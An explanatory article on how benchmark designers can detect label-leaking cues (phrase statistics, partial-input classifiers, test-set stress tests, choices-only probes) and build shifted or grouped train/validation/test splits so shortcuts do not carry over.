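# Splitting benchmarks so that shortcuts do not carry over between validation and test

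## Why a random split lets a shortcut through

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to compare models. Each item has an input and a correct answer, called the label. In a fact-checking benchmark, the input might be a claim and a passage of evidence, and the label might be "true" or "false". A model's score is the share of items it gets right, or a similar measure.

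Most designers divide the collection into three parts. Developers fit a model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set, also called the development set, for the choices that fitting leaves open. These include the architecture, when to stop training and the threshold at which a score counts as a "yes", according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers. They hold back the test set to evaluate the procedure once it is final. The test set has to be separate because choosing is a kind of fitting. If a team tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest test error, part of that low error is luck, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that it will understate the true error, sometimes substantially. The textbook recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end. *The emerging science of machine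 learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that in practice researchers put their test sets on the internet, and that the rankings of models still held up surprisingly well from one dataset to another, although the scores did not.

Benchmark items are usually assigned at random to the training, validation and test sets. This gives each set the same statistics, up to sampling noise, including the mix of topics and labels and the proportion of hard cases. Papers call this an IID (independent and identically distributed) or in-domain split; a plainer name is a same-distribution split. It is good for catching memorisation, because a model that does much better on the training set than on the test set has probably memorised particular items. But any accident of data collection that gives away the labels in the training set also gives them away in the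 validation and test sets.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in a dataset without being the reason the label is correct. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from cues instead of doing the task the benchmark is meant to test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three work equally well on new pictures made the same way, so no test set from the same distribution can show which rule a network has learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to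 chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

Moving the objects creates a shifted split, in which the relationship between cues and labels differs between the training and test sets. The papers call this out-of-distribution (OOD). *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) adds that the difference should involve features irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph. An item is cue-consistent if following the cue gives the right answer, and cue-conflicting if following it gives a wrong one.

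*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the mix of the two matters. The task is to classify biographies by occupation, and the cue is gender. The experiment uses one pool of 582 biographies, some of them edited to fill the rarer combinations, for three test sets. In the "matched" set, 276 of the 291 people in each class have the gender that went with that class in training. A rule based only on gender would get 95% right on this set, 5% on the "reversed" set, which swaps the proportions, and about half on the balanced set, where gender does not predict occupation.

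### Where cues come from

Annotators' habits leave cues in the items they write. In natural language inference, the task is to classify whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI benchmark, crowd workers received a premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers tended to use "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. They often added a purpose or a cause to neutral hypotheses, so that half of all hypotheses of twelve words or more were neutral. The instructions probably contributed, because their worked example turned dogs into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs of a hypothesis that follows. Having language models write the hypotheses instead does not help much. *Hypothesis-only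 Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same type of cues in model-written items. Classifiers that had learned one model's cues did better on other models' items than on human ones, which suggests that the models produce similar cues.

Templates produce cues even when no one writes the questions individually. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a template-made benchmark about the layout of rooms on video, is "2". In CV-Bench, where one question type asks which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 questions. Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8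 points without it. The training and test questions did not come from a random split of one dataset, so a shared generator is enough to carry a cue from training to test.

A third source of shortcuts is the place where the data was collected. A widely used fake-news corpus takes all its real articles from one news agency and its fake ones from other outlets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied an Urdu corpus in which the real articles were mostly short wire dispatches and the fake ones were 3.4 times as long. A language model trained on 80% of that corpus reached an F1 of 0.929 on the other 20% (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On a second Urdu corpus, in which both real and fake articles averaged about 165 words, the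 same kind of model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. Haroon reports an F1 of 0.005 for this transfer, which must be for the real articles alone, since calling everything fake is right half the time. The two corpora also differ in subject matter, so length may not be the only cause, but a model that treats long articles as fake would fail this way. In medicine, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray, and combined that with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

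Some cues reflect real correlations in the world. Cows often stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will find most cows. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer wanted to test, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is subjective. They also point out that collecting more data does not remove such cues.

### What the assignment has to depend on

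Suppose a collection contains 1,000 claims, half of them false. One phrase occurs in 200 of the claims, and 180 of those are false. The shortcut is to answer "false" whenever the phrase appears. The fact-checking benchmark FEVER has give-away phrases of this kind.

Let S be the variable that assigns a claim to the training, validation or test set. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a claim with the phrase is false, within the test set = odds in the whole collection × P(S = test | phrase, false) ÷ P(S = test | phrase, true).

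The odds in the whole collection are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1. Random assignment makes S independent of phrase and label, so the two probabilities are equal and cancel, and the odds are 9 to 1 in every part. A random test set of 200 claims will contain about 40 with the phrase, of which about 36 are false, give or take two. The shortcut gives the right answer for roughly 90% of the claims with the phrase. A model that also answers "true" whenever the phrase is missing gets 66% of the whole test set right without using any evidence, while a constant answer would get 50%.

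The designer could make S depend on the phrase alone, on the label alone, or on both:

| How the designer fills the test set | With phrase (false / true) | Without phrase (false / true) | Shortcut right on claims with the phrase | Odds ratio between phrase and falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36 / 4 | 64 / 96 | 90% | 13.5 |
| By phrase: 100 claims with it, 100 without | 90 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 90% | 13.5 |
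| By label: 50 false claims, 450 true | 18 / 18 | 32 / 432 | 50% | 13.5 |
| By phrase and label | 20 / 20 | 80 / 80 | 50% | 1 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a claim with the phrase is false, divided by the same odds for claims without it. At 1, the phrase carries no information about the label. In the third row, a model can still use the phrase to predict the label, because half of the claims with it are false, compared with 7% of those without it. The shortcut's hit rate has dropped to 50%, which could be mistaken for balance, only because false claims are now scarcer both with and without the phrase. Only an S that depends on phrase and label together changes the odds ratio.

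Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, set out the same four cases for samples that are skewed by accident. Selection that depends on the input alone leaves the relation between input and label intact. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which discarding noisy CT scans preserves the link between image and tumour volume. The link changes if selection still depends on the volume once the image is known. Zadrozny considered selection on both input and label hopeless for a learner. The designer of a shifted split deliberately selects on both, but the cue is the only part of the input used. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, does this by assigning items according to question type and answer. As long as the evidence determines every label, a model that uses the evidence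 loses no accuracy from the shift.

S can depend on cue and label indirectly, through a third variable such as the publisher or the topic, so a designer who splits by publisher may break the link between a cue and the label without having noticed the cue. If every claim with the phrase goes into the test set, the phrase predicts the label as well there as it did before the split, but a model cannot have learned it from the training set, though it may have learned it elsewhere.

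A drawback of the balanced row is that it uses all 20 true claims that contain the phrase, so every remaining claim with the phrase is labeled "false". The rarest combination of cue and label limits how large a balanced test can be.

Repeating the random split with a different seed still lets shortcuts through. Verma's best simple classifier scored an F1 of 0.9905 on the fake-news test set and averaged 0.9916 over five different partitions of the remaining data. These similar scores show that the estimate is stable, but it would be just as stable if the classifier only recognised a news agency's house style.

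### Contamination is a different fault

Contamination means that the test items were in the model's training data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, list it separately from what they call artifact issues, where specific cues allow success without the intended reasoning. Both problems inflate scores. Removing the copies or writing new items fixes contamination, but new items produced by the same process will contain the same cues.

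Verma's corpus had both problems. In a plain random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered a simple classifier's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9865. Also deleting the agency's name lowered it to 0.9814, still close to perfect, because the difference in house style remained.

Shortcuts and memorisation are harder to separate in large language models, because developers train them on much of the web and outsiders rarely know what the training data included. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, got around this by creating new items. They took sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia since September 2026, had two language models write hypotheses for them, and kept the items on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. Of the 368 items, 168 imitated the style of MNLI, a successor to SNLI, and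 148 avoided its best-known cues. They then deleted all the nouns, which a human reader would need. Eight language models, none of which could have been trained on the items, kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. All eight kept more on the MNLI-style items. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, including words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more on the cue-free items.

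Most of these items had only one human annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the exact effect sizes should be treated with some caution. Still, memorization does not easily explain the reversal. The older benchmarks also provide evidence against it, because the open-weight models' accuracy fell at least as much on items whose source text appeared in a public pre-training corpus as on the rest. The models could do the task without the cue, since they got 93–98% of the cue-free items right when the text was intact, but a high score on MNLI cannot show which of the two routes a model took.

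### What a designer can do

Grouping keeps all items with a common origin, such as one source page, patient or template, on the same side of the split. Shifting assigns items to the training and test sets by cue and label together, so that the answer that usually goes with a cue in training is rarely correct in the test set. A designer can also choose rare cases for the test set, especially those where the cue suggests the wrong answer. Pairing means writing a near-copy of each item with the same phrase but the opposite label. Filtering removes items that a weak model can already predict. The validation set needs the same care whichever method is used, because developers who tune on items that share the training set's cue will tend to pick the settings that best exploit that cue.

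## Finding the cues that two splits share

A designer has to find the link between a cue and a label before breaking it. Reading items one at a time rarely works, because a give-away phrase looks ordinary in any single item and only stands out in a count over thousands. An audit therefore starts with phrase counts, which take little compute and produce a readable list. It then moves to classifiers given only part of the input, which can pick up cues nobody thought to count, and finally to a model trained on the test set itself.

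### Counting phrases

The obvious statistic is p(l|w), the share of the occurrences of a phrase w that fall in items with label l. It favours rare phrases, since a phrase that occurs only once has p(l|w) = 1 for whichever label it happened to land on. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, an audit of the FEVER benchmark, ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI) instead:

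LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs in items with label l, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases, and p(l) is the overall share of label l. The logarithm measures how much the phrase raises the chance of the label. Multiplying by p(w, l) means a phrase ranks high only if it is also common enough to affect a benchmark score.

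Suppose that a collection of claims contains 10,000 two-word phrases, half of them in false claims. Three of the phrases might look like this:

| Phrase | Occurrences | In false claims | p(false given phrase) | LMI × 10⁶ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 139 | 1.4 |
| A give-away phrase | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 10,580 | 11.3 |
| A common, nearly neutral phrase | 600 | 330 | 0.55 | 3,145 | 2.4 |

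For the give-away phrase, p(w, l) is 180/10,000 = 0.018 and the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.5 is 0.588, so LMI is 0.0106. The name would rank first by p(l|w) but ranks last by LMI, with a score about 1/76 that of the give-away phrase.

In FEVER, the evidence can support a claim, refute it or be insufficient to decide. Schuster and colleagues ranked the two-word phrases in the training set and looked up the same phrases in the development set. The top phrases for "refuted" were "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to", as one would expect if annotators made false claims by negating true ones. Refuted claims accounted for 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set and 90% in the development set.

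The increase from 83% to 90% comes almost entirely from the mix of labels. Refuted claims make up 20% of FEVER's training set but a third of its development set. Relative to those base rates, "did not" multiplies the odds of "refuted" by about 19 in training and about 18 in development, so the cue is about equally strong in both. Looking up the phrases in both sets also rules out coincidences. The top ten training phrases for "not enough information" include the names Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice, none of which occurs in the development claims.

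It is harder to tell how many claims the cues affect. Schuster and colleagues write that 57.6% of the refuted development claims contain one of the top 1,000 training phrases for that label, that 59.5% of "them" are labelled refuted, and that 34.3% of refuted claims are therefore potentially biased. But "them" cannot mean refuted claims, since all of those are labelled refuted. The 57.6% is probably the number of claims with any label that contain a listed phrase, divided by the 6,666 refuted claims. In that case, about 3,800 development claims contain a listed phrase and about 2,300 of those are refuted. This gives 34.3% of refuted claims, which is the safer figure to quote.

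LMI ranks phrases but has no cutoff below which a correlation is just noise. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a significance test for this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p̂ is the observed share of the label among the n occurrences of a word, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. SNLI, the inference benchmark, has a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so testing each at the 1% level would produce around 280 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues divided the level by the number of words, which raises the bar to a z of about 5. In the table above, only the give-away phrase clears it. With ten times as much data and the same 55%, the common phrase would reach 7.7 and clear it too.

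Slight annotator habits therefore produce detectable cues as a dataset grows. Gardner and colleagues model an annotator who discards a share r of the drafts in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then goes with the favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of cases. If the annotator discards one in five of these drafts, that share is 56% regardless of dataset size, and the deviation crosses the corrected threshold after about 2,000 occurrences of the word. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which a handwritten list of cues would probably miss.

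These weak cues do affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single-word inputs, words with a high z for a label raised that label's predicted probability 8 to 15 points more than words with a low z. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues also treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a language-understanding task, including "amazing" in positive film reviews. A designer who only wants to sort real reviews can reasonably disagree.

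A list of phrases can also seem complete when it is not. Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words from a classifier's vocabulary for the fake-news corpus, and its F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. House style is spread over the whole vocabulary, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.933. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found the same problem in benchmarks for identifying which step in an AI agent's log caused a failure. For one agent, a simple classifier that scored each step separately picked the faulty step in all 311 logs. Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered this only to 98.4%, because the classifier relied mostly on words like "already", "so" and "now".

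### Classifiers with part of the input

A partial-input classifier avoids the need for a list. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label, such as the claim without its evidence.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
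3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training items.
4. Score it on the shortened test items.

If the classifier beats a constant answer, the part contains information about the label that carries over from one set to the other.

On FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on the claims alone. It got 61.7% of the development claims right, where a constant answer gets 33.3%. NSMN, a leading system from the FEVER competition that did use the evidence, got 69.7%. Evidence was supposed to be the point of the task, and it was worth 8 points. (These are development scores because the FEVER organisers keep the test labels hidden. Schuster and colleagues tuned their classifier on a fifth of the training set, so the development set was still fresh.)

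A claim-only classifier could also succeed by using world knowledge, just as a person can reject "Paris is the capital of Spain" without evidence. To measure this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler sentence classifier twice, once with pretrained word vectors, which contain some of that knowledge, and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones. So at least 20.8 of the 24 points that the pretrained version gained over the baseline came from patterns in FEVER itself. The control does not cover BERT, because BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. BERT's extra 4.4 points could come from world knowledge or from its being a better classifier.

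The problem persisted after it was publicized. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on only one sentence of each pair in ten inference datasets, and every dataset leaked the label to some extent. Using the hypothesis alone, accuracy was 71.6% on SNLI and 61.5% on OCNLI, a Chinese dataset from 2020, compared with 34% and 37% for always giving the same answer. It was still 65.3% and 57.1% on later versions of SNLI and MNLI that their designers had built to be free of such cues. Among the datasets with balanced labels, judged by whichever sentence gave the higher accuracy, the least leaky was one in which people had edited existing items so that the label changed. Accuracy on that dataset was 41.9% from the premises alone and 39.0% from the hypotheses alone.

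The partial input does not have to include any text. In Verma's corpus, the "subject" field alone gives an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles share no subjects. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of constructed conversations labelled harmful, productive or neutral. Fields such as the source dataset and the template family predict the label with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.9946. This score shows that the label follows from how the item was made, but it does not estimate what a model under test could exploit, because the model would not normally receive these fields. In this case, much of the same information is also in the text, since a classifier based on one- and two-word phrases still scores above 0.92.

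### Training on the test set

Many current benchmarks have no training set, so a partial-input classifier has nothing to learn from. One workaround is to prompt a large model with the partial input and measure its accuracy. For image and video benchmarks, this is the "blind" test, in which the model answers without seeing the image or video. But this only measures what the model can already do, so it misses patterns in the question templates that the model has had no chance to learn.

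The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues divides the test set into five parts, or folds. A small language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds, without any images, and then answers the questions in the fifth. This is repeated until each fold has been held out once, so every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, this bias score s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's number is to the correct answer. The designer averages the scores over all questions and compares the result with the same model's average before it trained on the folds. The difference shows how much the model learned from the test set's own text. The procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

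In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Brown and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (room layouts on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (object counts, positions and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
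| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar serves as a control because its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. In an ordinary blind test, the untrained model scores about chance on both MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench (25.5), so the test cannot distinguish them. Training raises the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

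Most of the gains are reasonably stable, but CV-Bench's varies from about 13 to 18 points between reruns. The untrained model often answered CV-Bench questions with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave it chance credit for those answers. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points by including what the model gained from learning the answer format. MMMU's result also depends on the measure, since the share of questions on which the correct option has the highest probability rises by 5.4 points, but the correct option's average probability does not rise.

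Random folds, like random splits, can separate VSI-Bench questions about the same room, so a model may be trained on one question and tested on another that it helps to answer. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all questions about a scene in the same fold. The language model's gain only fell from 17.9 to 17.0, so nearly all of what it had learned applies to rooms outside its training folds. Grouping had a larger effect on their second diagnostic, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that uses hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object. Its score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, which removed almost half of its advantage over always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question (34.0). The loss was mostly in questions about the order in which objects appear. On CV-Bench, grouping by image made little difference (56.1 and 55.7).

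The random forest is useful because a designer can inspect which features it relies on. For questions about object size, nearly all of its predictive power comes from one feature, the average size of that type of object in the other folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a model can estimate their size without the video. But hand-made features can easily leak the answer. One of the features that Brown and colleagues had to exclude looked up how often the question's own correct answer occurred. They suggest checking for leaks by shuffling the labels in the held-out fold and confirming that none of its features change.

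The test might exaggerate the danger, since it trains a model on the correct answers to other test questions, which a model under evaluation should never have. This does not seem to be much of a concern for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on separate questions from the same templates, and it gained about as much without the video (18.8 points) as Qwen2-7B did from training on test questions. For a benchmark without templates, a high score could reflect quirks of that set of questions, and a designer would need a second batch from the same source to find out.

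The scores of individual questions are less reliable than the average score. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with another model of similar size, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions were still among the top 1,000. This matters more for deciding which questions to remove than for deciding whether a benchmark has a problem.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

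The same idea works for text benchmarks if the model gets the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half.

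| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 25% | 87% |

Some of the cues are obvious. In one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, the correct answer, "0", is the only one of the ten options without a unit. In another, the correct option is a list several times as long as the other options. Having language models write the wrong options seems to strengthen such cues. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU's four options to ten, and the classifier's margin over chance rose from 14 points to 31.

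If the audit prompts a model instead of training one, it has to correct for the model's preferred answer position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on a Ukrainian examination for judges, again without the questions. On a set of 8,128 items with four options, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance. But it had answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the items. To estimate the score that position preference alone would produce, one multiplies the share of a model's answers at each position by the share of correct answers there and adds up the products. For Llama this gives 28.7%, half a point below its actual score. For GPT-5.6 it gives only 25.0%, while the model scored 51.5%.

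Ovcharov also used a cleaner method, placing the correct option at each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, whatever its position preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12% right with the correct option at A and 65% with it at D, so it strongly prefers later positions. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, and GPT-5.6's to 201%, so both models were also using the wording of the options.

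How well models can answer without seeing the question depends heavily on the format of the options. LEXam, another legal benchmark, has options like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing on their own. Ovcharov found that models perform at chance on LEXam when the question is removed.

### Patterns to learn and knowledge a model already has

A model may score high on partial input either because it learned a pattern from the dataset, such as "2" being the usual answer to counting questions, or because it can answer from general knowledge. Brown and colleagues give the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator, which most people could answer without seeing it.

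Comparing scores before and after training helps to distinguish prior knowledge from learnable patterns. On MMMU, training on the other folds improved Qwen2-7B's score little or not at all, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Blind scores also rise with the size of the language model on MMMU, but stay flat on VSI-Bench. These results suggest that blind answers rely on knowledge on MMMU and on learnable patterns on VSI-Bench. The evidence for MMMU is indirect, though, because a stronger model than Qwen2-7B might have learned patterns that it missed.

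The remedy depends on this distinction. If claims containing "did not" tend to be labeled "refuted", the designer can move items between the training and test sets so that the pattern no longer helps a model. Moving items cannot stop a model from using its knowledge of how tall refrigerators are, so the designer has to write different questions, for instance about an unusually small refrigerator, or report the blind score next to the full one.

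For multiple-choice questions, some of this knowledge is what the benchmark was supposed to test. One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code can spot the right wording without the question. Ovcharov checked whether the models had memorised the published examination by hiding one of the wrong options and asking for its text. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the items. But without the question, it did no better on those items than on the rest.

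Models that see only the answer options also guess the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the options of questions from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces for ARC. In some, the model relied on a crude cue, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed a question and then picked the correct option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong one. Reasoning traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although these passed three standard checks.

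*From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve current models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options. This makes choices-only accuracy harder to interpret as models improve. In 2018, a classifier that did well when given only half of the input was almost certainly exploiting cues. A current model that does well may instead be using the options as evidence about the missing question, and the score alone does not show which. Balepur and colleagues suggest reading the traces and fixing the items that a model solved by a crude cue. In one ARC question, Gemini had picked the correct answer because it was the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. When that answer was replaced with one that does belong there, Gemini could no longer identify it from the options.

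### What a clean audit leaves open

A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of cues, because the probe may have been too weak to find them. Qwen3-4B gets 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and 41% after fine-tuning. Models prompted without the question did worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, than on the original. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier got 93% on GoldenSwag, 6 points more than on HellaSwag.

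A stronger model can have the same effect as training. Ovcharov arrived at the 8,128 judge-examination items by removing those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer without the question. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below chance, so the set looked clean when tested with Haiku. GPT-5.6 still answered more than half of them correctly without the question. All of these scores are lower bounds on what someone could exploit, and a designer should report which probe was used and whether it was trained.

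Other cues exist only in the combination of the parts, so no partial-input classifier can detect them. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, but each pair of code words occurs with only one label. A classifier given one sentence therefore learns nothing from the code words, while a classifier given both can get every item right without understanding either sentence.

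To find out whether real data contains anything similar, they added the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only classifier. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a net gain of 15% of the items it had failed. For example, adding the word "camera" led it to classify the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" correctly. In the training set, children near cameras are usually smiling, so the hypothesis is probably false. It is debatable whether this is a cue or a sensible guess about the world, but it is certainly not an inference from the premise. An audit of full-input cues has to include such combinations deliberately, although nobody can list them all.

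Saxon and colleagues search for cues without naming them in advance. They feed the annotator-written sentences to a model trained on full inputs and sort the model's internal representations of them into 50 clusters. If the sentences carried no information about the label, every cluster would have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. When one label dominates a cluster, its sentences have something in common, and a person can read them to find out what. The method still depends on the model, since a cue that the model's representations do not separate will not form a cluster.

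### Whether a model uses the cue

These audits show that a shortcut would work on the data, but not that a particular model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on SNLI's hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on the full pairs, which scored 91%. They then picked 300 items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting one had got right, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get almost all of these rewritten items wrong. The full-input model got 73% right, while a word-counting classifier with the same input got 16%.

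Their paper's title slightly overstates the result, though. Accuracy ranged from 90% on contradictions that had become entailments to 42% on neutral items that had become entailments. The model used the premise in most cases, but it made far more mistakes than on ordinary items.

In a more recent example from Xu and Gao, some models use a cue and others do not. The designers of the agent benchmark made faulty logs by inserting an error at one step and letting the agent continue. For one agent, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so the last step with any reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 logs. Small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1, without that training, found it 58.8% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error. The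 fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. With the original logs, the models that had learned the shortcut would have been 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on the leaderboard.

A check that takes less work is to measure a model's accuracy on the items that the cue-only classifier gets wrong, which Xu and Gao call residual accuracy. On a second benchmark of agent failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier given only the words of the current step each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed. It also found 54.5% of the failures that agents had produced on their own, against 20.0% for the classifier, while the classifier did better on failures that the benchmark's designers had inserted. Their overall scores were equal because about two-thirds of the test items were inserted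 failures.

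## Keeping related items on the same side of a split

Deleting the cues that an audit finds often leaves others behind, as happened with the fake-news corpus. To make a grouped split, the designer only has to know where each item came from and doesn't need a list of cues, because whatever a model learns in training about one source page, template or patient doesn't help it on the test set.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. In 41 of them, the training and test sets share a source or contain an identical series. Another 65 come with too little information to check for such overlap.

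### How to build a grouped split

1. For every item, record each origin that could carry a cue: the source page, the template, the annotator who wrote it, the patient, the recording device, the dataset it was copied from.
2. Link any two items that share an origin, and any two that are copies or near-copies.
3. Follow the links. Two items belong to the same linked set if a chain of links connects them, even if they have nothing directly in common. (In graph theory, these sets are the connected components.)
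4. Assign each linked set whole to training, validation or test. Start with the largest set, and put each one where it brings the sizes and label shares closest to their targets.
5. Confirm that no origin occurs in more than one part, and compare the label shares.

Take eight claims, each with a source page and a template:

| Claim | Source page | Template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | A |
| 2 | Paris | B |
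| 3 | Rome | B |
| 4 | Lima | C |
| 5 | Lima | C |
| 6 | Oslo | D |
| 7 | Oslo | E |
| 8 | Cairo | E |

Claims 1 and 3 share neither a page nor a template, but claim 2 links them because it shares a page with claim 1 and a template with claim 3. The linked sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, which could become the training, validation and test sets.

Now suppose that Ana wrote the odd-numbered claims and Ben the even-numbered ones. If the designer adds the writer as an origin, all eight claims join into one set that can't be split, because Ana and Ben both wrote about Paris. This easily happens in real collections, where a few writers usually cover many pages.

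One option is to group only by the origin with the strongest cues and state that the others cross the split. Another is to hold out both writers and pages, and discard any item for which only one of the two is held out. If Ben, Oslo and Cairo are held out, claims 6 and 8 form the test set, claims 1, 3 and 5 form the training set, and claims 2, 4 and 7 are discarded. In a larger collection, holding out 20% of the writers and, independently, 20% of the pages leaves about 4% of the items for testing and 64% for training, and loses 32%. Giving each writer separate pages and templates from the start loses fewer items.

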